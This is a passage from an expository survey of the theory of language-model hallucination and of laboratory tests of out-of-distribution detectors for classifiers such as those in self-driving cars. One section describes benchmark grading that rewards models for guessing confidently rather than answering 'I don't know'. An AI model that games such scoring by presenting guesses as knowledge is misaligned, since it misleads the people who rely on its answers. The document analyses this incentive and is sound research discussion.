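The density argument bears directly on whether a crash scene was unlike the training data. A scene may be rare when described by its pixels but common when described by the positions and speeds of the objects in it, so an investigator who calls a scene unusual has to say in what respect.

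## What can be proved about hallucination in language models

Most of the theorems about classifiers and detectors concern a gap between the training distribution and the inputs a system receives in use. For language models, theorists have proved that errors can arise without such a gap. Under certain conditions, a model trained only on true statements and used on material from the same source will still produce falsehoods, at a rate its developers can estimate from the training data. These conditions fit some kinds of fact, such as birthdays, much better than others.

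### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Its theorem does not cover systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

The proof begins with an old way of estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a source produces n independent statements, and that each one is fact y with probability p(y). The missing mass is the probability that the next statement is a fact that the sample lacks. Its expected value is

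Σ p(y) (1 − p(y))^n

because fact y must be absent from all n statements and then appear. The expected share of the sample that consists of facts appearing exactly once is

Σ p(y) (1 − p(y))^(n−1)

The two sums differ by at most 1/n, so counting the facts that appear once gives an estimate of the missing mass. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The count is divided by the total number of statements rather than by the number of distinct facts. If 100 statements give Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays once each, the estimate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 facts appear only once.

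The other ingredient is calibration. For ordinary predictions this means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Kalai and Vempala adapt the idea to a model that generates text. Among the facts and falsehoods that the model produces with probability z, however it words them, the average probability of appearing in the source must also be z. Such a model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does. It has no means of telling which of them are true, and far more are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

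hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear only once in it. About one in five further birthday statements from the same source would then concern someone whose birthday is missing from the data. A calibrated model guesses in those cases and is right about once in 365 times, so its expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. The model may still give the correct birthdays for the people whose birthdays appear once. Its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing, and the share of statements that appear once only estimates how often those people come up.

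The 99% formula is too weak to guarantee this figure. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The formula works better for facts with very many false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

The theorem also requires several idealised conditions:

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every training statement is true | Web text contains errors |
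| Statements are independent, and the source never changes | Copied text; facts that go out of date |
| Each document contains at most one fact | A biography contains dozens |
| Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts | True-or-false questions |
| No unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the rest | A person who eats the same lunch every day |
| The model writes without a prompt | Users ask questions |

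Kalai and Vempala chose an easy setting because a model that must err there will probably err in a harder one. This reasoning is sound for the first two rows, since false or outdated training text is unlikely to make a model more truthful. They concede that other departures from the easy setting could help the model. For example, putting several facts in each document might reduce hallucination. The fifth row matters most, because any pattern that makes some unseen statements more likely than others gives the model a way to guess well.

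The result therefore predicts different hallucination rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches describe a meal mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. It should invent references to published articles much less often, since even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these inventions must have another cause, perhaps too little capacity to store every title. They also describe a nearly calibrated program that hallucinates at no more than the estimated rate, which shows that nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. The program memorises its training facts and mixes in random unseen statements, so it is useless as a language model.

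### From generating text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model whose probabilities distinguish poorly between valid and invalid statements must also generate errors.

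Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the items in the judging test come from the training distribution, which is free of errors here, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The language model becomes a judge by a simple rule, which accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_J for the judge's error rate on the test. Then

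err ≥ 2 err_J − |V|/|E| − m

where m measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. Now suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share r of the training distribution, and so r/2 of the test. At least r − m of the model's output must then consist of items at or below the 1/|E| threshold. There are only |V| valid statements, so those below the threshold account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The remainder, at least r − m − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

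The birthday result follows from it. If the training data lacks a person's birthday, no judge can distinguish the right date from a wrong one better than a coin toss, on average. If 20% of the questions are about such people, the judge errs on at least about 10% of the test, and doubling this gives a minimum of about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version with prompts, in which the training data may also contain the answer "I don't know". For N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

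err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

where s is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term costs only half a percentage point. With s = 20%, m = 0 and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 7.7%. With 100 million examples it is 18.0%, and a matching theorem describes a calibrated algorithm that errs at most 20.1% of the time. The estimate of 20% is therefore a good one for large collections of truly arbitrary facts.

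The size of m depends on training. If a model gives statements above the threshold too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the training penalty, so a training process able to make such simple adjustments will tend to remove the discrepancy. This argument applies to the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Later training on ratings or rewards optimizes for other objectives and can undo calibration.

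The inequality also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles it is too far back. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model must be wrong at least half the time when the two cases are equally common, however much data it is trained on.

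A more modern example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Language models receive text as tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure mainly to a poor model.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

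Base models hallucinate because they imitate a source they have only partly learned. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce hallucination, so a separate explanation is needed for why it persists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

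"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever a search finds nothing useful.

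Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, against zero from abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would fit a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average if it answers, one that is 90% sure gains 0.6, and one that is exactly 75% sure breaks even. With t = 0 the penalty disappears and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

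The arithmetic is correct, but it establishes only an incentive to guess. It explains why released models hallucinate only if developers tune or select their models for these scores. That is plausible, given the attention leaderboards receive, but it is an empirical claim that the proof does not establish. Changing the scores would also not prevent confident errors, because a model that assigns 95% confidence to a wrong answer would still give it under any of these thresholds up to 0.9.

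### Innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, even giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. They relate this rate to the hallucination rate using two of the earlier assumptions, that at most K statements are true out of a far larger number of possible ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

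Since the training data contains only truths, any falsehood must be a new statement, so a model that hallucinates also innovates. Conversely, let U be the set of unseen statements. At most K of them are true and all have the same chance, so each is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that ever produces a new statement therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

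hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and δ = 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false, weighted by how often the model produces each one. The formula does not include calibration.

The new bound is also an improvement because it does not depend on the size of the training data. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts about Kn/(δ|U|), where n is the number of training statements. With the figures above, that term reaches 100 percentage points at n = 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala could remove the dependence on n only by adding another assumption. Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption, but their bound becomes much weaker when they restate it in terms of missing mass, because they must divide by K + 1. With a missing mass of 20% and a million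 facts, it guarantees only that a calibrated model hallucinates in at least about one in five million outputs. The new result is therefore informative mainly for someone who can measure the innovation rate directly, by checking how often a model's statements are absent from its training data.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out successful generalisation from the start. A model that has learned addition can innovate without hallucinating, by producing a correct sum that nobody has written down before.

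Das and Srivastava used a looser setting, training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The innovation rate closely followed the hallucination rate, as judged by a human and four language models. But the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual errors in modern systems.

### The dispute over inevitability

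Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, where a computable function assigns a single correct output to each input. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument.

The proof starts with a set of models that a computer program can list as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model. We also list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then choose f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model in the set is then wrong at least once. If we choose f so that its answer to each sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

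The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any such list of models there is some possible world in which they all hallucinate. In that world, the correct answers depend on what the models output. The proof does not show whether a model must hallucinate about birthdays or court cases in the actual world. Xu and colleagues do identify real tasks that exceed what a model can compute in the time available, though a model could decline to do them. One example is listing all the strings of a given length, whose number doubles with each added character.

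In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) accepts the earlier paper's conclusion but rejects its argument. He points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and no model can make infinitely many errors. He also objects that the paper's definition of hallucination treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. According to Xu's summary, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough good data and suitable algorithms. A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make an error in use. For example, if users send input number i with probability 1/2^i, a model that is wrong on every input from the thirtieth onwards errs about twice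 in a billion uses.

The simplest counterexample is a system that abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not cover models with access to outside knowledge. The disagreement is therefore partly about which systems count as language models.

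Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated in their sense. They define calibration by comparing a model's output with its training text, so a model that replies "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in that text is miscalibrated. Such a model need not be overconfident, because it could still be calibrated in the ordinary sence, where 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

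The counterexample is also consistent with Das and Srivastava's result, because the database never innovates and the calculator innovates only on systematic facts, which their assumptions exclude.

Avoiding hallucination this way makes a model less useful, since people want models that go beyond a fixed list. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. It should be able to double 1, and "I don't know" would be a poor answer. Developers need to know how many correct answers they must give up to avoid a given number of false ones, but none of these proofs shows this for a deployed system.

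### Is hallucination an out-of-distribution error?

Xu gives the fullest argument that hallucination is an OOD error. He treats it as a failure of generalisation, and distinguishes a "closed world", where training and test distributions match, from an open one, where the future need not resemble the past. He argues that more data can reduce hallucination to a low level in a closed world, but that some is unavoidable in an open one because no finite experience guarantees a correct answer to a new question.

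He is right that a question about an unseen fact takes a model beyond its data, but that alone does not make a wrong answer an OOD error. Every photograph that engineers hold back for testing also takes a classifier beyond its data, so by the same reasoning every error on a new image would be an OOD error, even an error on another sunny street in the training city. In the birthday example, questions with unseen answers make up a fifth of the training distribution, so as a kind of input they belong to its long tail and are not OOD.

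The mathematics allows us to treat each person as a separate kind of input, which would make nearly every birthday question in the tail out of distribution. But the same question about two obscure dentists would then be in distribution for one and out of distribution for the other, only because chance put one of them in the data.

The test of cause also separates the two failures. Changing a missed worker's coat from yellow to grey brings the image closer to the training data without changing the right answer. No such change helps with a birthday the model hasn't learned. Rewording the question in the most familiar way doesn't supply the date, and asking about Einstein instead changes the right answer. Fixing the error requires adding the birthday to the training data.

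The two failures should also look different in a model's probabilities. A calibrated base model that knows nothing about a person's birthday spreads its probability over the possible dates, giving each about 1/365. Anyone who can see those probabilities can tell that the date is a guess, even if the model prints only one. By contrast, the confidence of the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied approaches certainty far from their training data. Cummings's claim that such models cannot assess their own estimates therefore does not follow from the theory of hallucination, but experiments are needed to show how well the probabilities of released chatbots still reveal guesses.

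Part of Xu's classification also counts against simply equating hallucination with out-of-distribution error. In what he calls a Type I hallucination, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, so the error cannot be blamed on the fact's absence. He does not count outdated answers as hallucinations. Yet when a model names last year's champion because its training data ends there, the right answer to the same question has changed, which is a clear distribution shift. By the usual definition, the model's answer is also a hallucination.

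The main argument against attributing hallucination to distribution shift is that Kalai and Vempala's lower bound holds when training and use share one distribution. The bound shows that hallucination does not require a shift, but it does not establish how many hallucinations in actual use come from shifts. People do not ask questions in the proportions in which facts appear in web text. Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination when prompts come from a different distribution, and Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as they do, that prompts match the training distribution.

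A language model's error rate can rise when users ask about obscure subjects more often, even if the kinds of question are familiar, just as a self-driving car's error rate can rise when it drives in the rain more often. Suppose the training data lacks the answers to 20% of the birthday questions in the training distribution and to 60% of the birthday questions users ask. A model that always guesses when the answer is missing and gets the rest right would have an error rate of about 20% on the training distribution and about 60% on users' questions.

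A second argument against the view is that Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as only one additional cause of error, alongside computational difficulty and false training data. This is weaker evidence, because a list of causes does not show how common each one is. Their analysis of the letter-counting failure is more useful. They argue that DeepSeek-V3 did not fail mainly because such questions were unusual in training, since DeepSeek-R1 answers the same question correctly. This comparison is a reasonable test of the cause if the two models had similar training data, which Kalai and colleagues assume but do not show.

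Some hallucinations are still OOD errors in the full sense. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true continuation, and ordinary text rarely contains a sentence that starts this way and then admits that the writer has no idea. A model that makes up names may do so because the prompt is strange. One could test this by replacing the elves with a real group that is similarly obscure and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

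Out-of-distribution (OOD) errors and hallucinations also overlap when a model should abstain. A chatbot that has learned when to say "I don't know" has in effect learned, from a limited set of examples, to classify questions by whether it can answer them. On an unusual question this classifier may fail, so that the model answers when it should have declined. That failure is an OOD error, even if the model lacks the answer for an ordinary reason. Xu makes the same objection to separate hallucination detectors, which must also generalise beyond their training examples.

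## Laboratory tests of out-of-distribution detectors

The impossibility theorems give no failure rates for particular detectors, so researchers measure these rates on collections of images. They train a classifier on one collection, mix images held back from training with images from a second collection, and check how well the detector tells the two groups apart. The results vary enormously depending on the second collection.

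### Confidence as a score

Most detectors compute one number for each input and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the classifier's maximum softmax probability as this number. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that is still hard to beat.

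A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so a high confidence was misleading on its own. Comparing confidences still helped distinguish digits from noise, because a randomly chosen digit received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

That probability is the AUC used in the learnability theorems. Most tests call it the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for one that ranks every familiar input above every out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and photographs of scenes as the foreign one. The same detector score also helped identify the classifier's mistakes on familiar photographs, with an AUROC of 93%.

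AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Many papers instead report FPR95, which is easy to misread. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. "Miss rate" below means FPR95.

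### Energy and distance

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their overall size:

E(x) = −T log( e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T) )

T is the temperature, normally 1, and the detector flags inputs with high energy. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number received nearly equal confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

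The energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average miss rate from 51% to 33% across six out-of-distribution datasets, but average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of house numbers, the miss rate improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%. The better detector can therefore depend on the threshold an engineer intends to use.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is in theory aligned with the density of the inputs, but ordinary training doesn't tie energy to density. Adding the same number to every logit for an input changes its energy but not its confidences or the training penalty. Energy also doesn't solve the problem of inputs very far from the training data. In the earlier example with logits of 2a and a, the energy is close to −2a, so the most distant inputs look the most familiar.

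Another approach measures distance inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took the numbers that a network computes just before its logits, known as features. They calculated the mean features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around those means. An input with features φ(x) gets the score

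M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The detector's score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance scales each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when it is in the first feature and 0.25 when it is in the second.

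With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and a 5% false-alarm rate, this distance detected 54.5% of house-number images, compared with 32.5% for maximum softmax probability. Lee and colleagues increased the detection rate to 96.4% by slightly altering each image to raise its score, which further separated familiar and unfamiliar images, and by combining distances from several layers of the network.

### Training on sample outliers

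These methods use a classifier that has seen only familiar data. In outlier exposure, engineers also show it a collection of foreign images during training and penalise it for confident answers on them:

L = E_in[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + α E_out[ ℓ(f(x′), u) ]

In this formula, u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and α sets how much the foreign images x′ count. Liu and colleagues compared this method, outlier exposure, with a version that lowers energy for familiar images and raises it for foreign ones. Both used a huge collection of small web images, excluding those that appear in the CIFAR sets. Average miss rates on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version.

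Those scores are excellent, but a collection that broad probably contains images similar to the test images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated outlier exposure with a different outlier set. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, though not for handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, and it also fell on ordinary test images. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report about the same accuracy on ordinary test images after energy training.

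The loss under changed conditions matters for self-driving cars because training a classifier to give low confidence to all unusual inputs may also lower its confidence when it classifies pedestrians in fog.

Engineers can instead add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The extra class works if its examples resemble the unexpected inputs the network later receives, and Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where each unexpected input is different.

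### Likelihood under a generative model

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flagging low-density inputs can fail badly with generative models, which estimate the density of their training data. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on house numbers. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

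| Glow's training data | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Photographs of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^3300 in density. A detector that flagged low densities would flag the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

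Nalisnick and colleagues also saw this reversal in a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

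Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. If the training distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, values from a curve with the same mean and standard deviation 1 lie closer to the peak on average. Their average log-density is therefore higher than that of the training data, by (4 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.375. Added up over thousands of pixels, such differences become very large. They derived the effect for a restricted form of Glow, using an approximation they admit is crude. They also tested it by greying the images, which reduces variation, and the likelihood rose as predicted.

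Researchers have since proposed other causes of this failure. Li and colleagues cite researchers who attribute it to coupling layers, the building blocks of models such as Glow. Those layers cannot be the whole cause, since the PixelCNN and the autoencoder don't have them. Researchers also disagree about whether the failure comes from density itself, as Le Lan and Dinh argue, or from imperfect models, as Zhang's group argues.

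Li and colleagues argue that the density of familiar inputs doesn't by itself determine the probability that an input is OOD. That probability depends on a ratio of densities like the one Le Lan and Dinh propose. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar density flags familiar values near −2 as well as high values, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model centred far below zero describes the familiar data badly, but it ranks higher values as more likely to be OOD and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. To choose that model, an engineer would have to know in advance that the OOD values would be high.

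Nalisnick and colleagues note that other groups have still detected OOD inputs with generative models, either by using a different score or by training the models on outliers. But Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a recent kind of image generator, also failed when they used its training loss as the score.

### Foreign inputs and near misses

House numbers look nothing like horses, so it is striking when a detector fails to separate them, and success is little evidence that it can handle harder cases. Researchers call inputs that are obviously unlike the training data "far-OOD" and those that closely resemble it "near-OOD". OpenOOD, a public benchmark from 2022, compares detectors under common conditions and groups its test collections into these two categories.

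The difference shows in older results for the energy score from *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). The figures are miss rates at 5% false alarms:

| Familiar data | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 45.2% | 34.7% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.7% |

The number of familiar classes matters at least as much as distance here. With 100 classes, the detector missed more than half of even the far images. The intermediate images were harder than the near ones.

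Most test results from before 2025 are for small images and small networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers, including newer designs, trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. Detection scores based on logits, such as maximum softmax probability and energy, had an average miss rate of over 60%.

One group of researchers traces many detector failures to features that familiar and foreign inputs share. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave both nearly the same features.

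Larger networks learn more features. To test how much this helps detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Real detectors can't train on the out-of-distribution images they have to catch, so Li and colleagues treat the classifier's AUROC as a ceiling. For DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the ceiling was still below 95% on a hard set of out-of-distribution images that resembled the in-distribution ones, and the best detector scored well below it.

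They describe the remaining error as irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The gap between the ceiling and real detectors is better evidence. Using only the most useful feature directions raised the distance method's AUROC by over 10 points on average in smaller models. But the directions that helped with one out-of-distribution dataset hurt with others, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which kind of data the system will encounter.

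### One unfamiliar frame in ten thousand

Test sets also contain far more OOD inputs than most deployed systems receive. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with scene photographs, two-thirds of the images were OOD. They warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other.

Suppose that one camera frame in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a million frames, 100 are OOD and 999,900 are familiar.

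- Real alarms: 95% × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 5% × 999,900 = 49,995

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are real. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 99%, higher than most of the results above. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall about 500-fold, to about 0.01%, for half of its alarms to be real.

At ten frames a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, too often for a car to brake each time. The same detector could still be useful for choosing recordings to label. A flagged frame has a 0.19% chance of being OOD, compared with 0.01% for a random frame, so reviewers would find OOD frames 19 times as fast by checking only flagged frames.

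The obvious way to reduce these errors is to combine frames. Suppose the car acts only if at least four of five consecutive frames trigger the detector, and an unfamiliar object stays in view for all five. If the detector's mistakes were independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.003% and the detection rate would rise to 97.7%. If one in 10,000 five-frame groups showed an unfamiliar object, about 77% of alarms would then be real.

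Mistakes in consecutive frames are not independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene. A reflection that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again a tenth of a second later. If one in 200 groups of familiar frames contains something that triggers the detector in every frame, the share of alarms that are real drops from 77% to about 2%. Voting also doesn't help when the detector misses an object in every frame, as it would if the object's features matched those of a familiar class. Collecting five frames takes half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

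Averaging over time works better for lasting changes, such as fog or a dirty lens. Guérin and colleagues suggest that the rate of OOD inputs in consecutive data could reveal a drop in performance, though they note that this is a different task from judging a single input. If 5% of frames normally trigger an alarm and the rate rises to 15% for several minutes, something has probably changed, even though no single alarm is reliable.

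### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Errors by a car's software matter to its passengers whether or not the input was unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose that monitors look for inputs "out of model scope", meaning those that the model gets wrong. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every OOD image and nothing else, in 54 combinations of a network and a foreign or altered image set. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also erred on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

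Their test sets contained many OOD images, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be if such images were rare. Suppose again that one frame in 10,000 is OOD, and that the model errs on all of those and on 1% of familiar frames. A perfect OOD detector would then catch only about 1% of the errors. The errors on OOD frames might still be the dangerous ones, but that would need separate evidence.

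Other researchers also distinguish detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from detecting wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, whether or not the input is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting errors and recommends separate names for the two tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" differently, to mean inputs that don't activate the internal features the model should base its answer on. Checking for those features could catch a confident answer with no proper basis, but an input might pass the check and still get a wrong answer.

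Li and colleagues also criticize what detectors measure. They want to identify inputs from a different distribution, but confidence scores measure doubt about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is justified. Confidence scores separated these photographs from photographs from other distributions with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues consider an alarm on such an ImageNet photograph a mistake even when the classifier's answer is wrong, in which case Guérin and colleagues consider the alarm useful.

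Li and colleagues extend the objection to methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for example by training several networks and comparing their answers. That uncertainty shrinks as the model trains on more familiar data, even if OOD inputs remain just as common. In a small test with three classes, more training data made OOD detection worse.

Defenders of OOD detection have a good argument when inputs belong to new classes, which are the subject of most detection research. A classifier with no label for kangaroos will get every kangaroo wrong, so these inputs are all both OOD and errors, as Guérin and colleagues accept. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* also gives a wider definition, under which a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition removes much of the conflict over unfamiliar inputs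 that the model gets right, but it doesn't help with errors on familiar inputs.

Another defence of detectors is that they work reasonably well in practice, as Garov and Chaudhuri say of the published benchmarks. Fang and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this when the images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. The test results agree for foreign images and small sets of classes, but much less for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. The results only partly support Cummings's claim that such models cannot judge their own estimates. A model's confidence gives some warning, often a useful one, but in most of these tests the warning was too weak to act on frame by frame.

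If a crashed car had been running a detector, an alarm just before impact would not establish that an unfamiliar scene caused the error, since detectors also raise alarms on familiar frames. The lack of an alarm would not show that the scene was familiar.

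## Experiments on hallucination in language models and its rate in use

Researchers can test an image classifier on photographs from a different collection than the one it was trained on, but language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure a question is unfamiliar to them. Most experiments on hallucination therefore start by measuring which questions a model can already answer, and treat a fact as unfamiliar if the model cannot produce it. Such a fact may still have been in the training data, because models can fail to retain what they were trained on.

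### Teaching a model new facts

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of worked examples. If those examples contain facts the model has not already learned, fine-tuning may teach it to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, with short answers from Wikidata, a public database.

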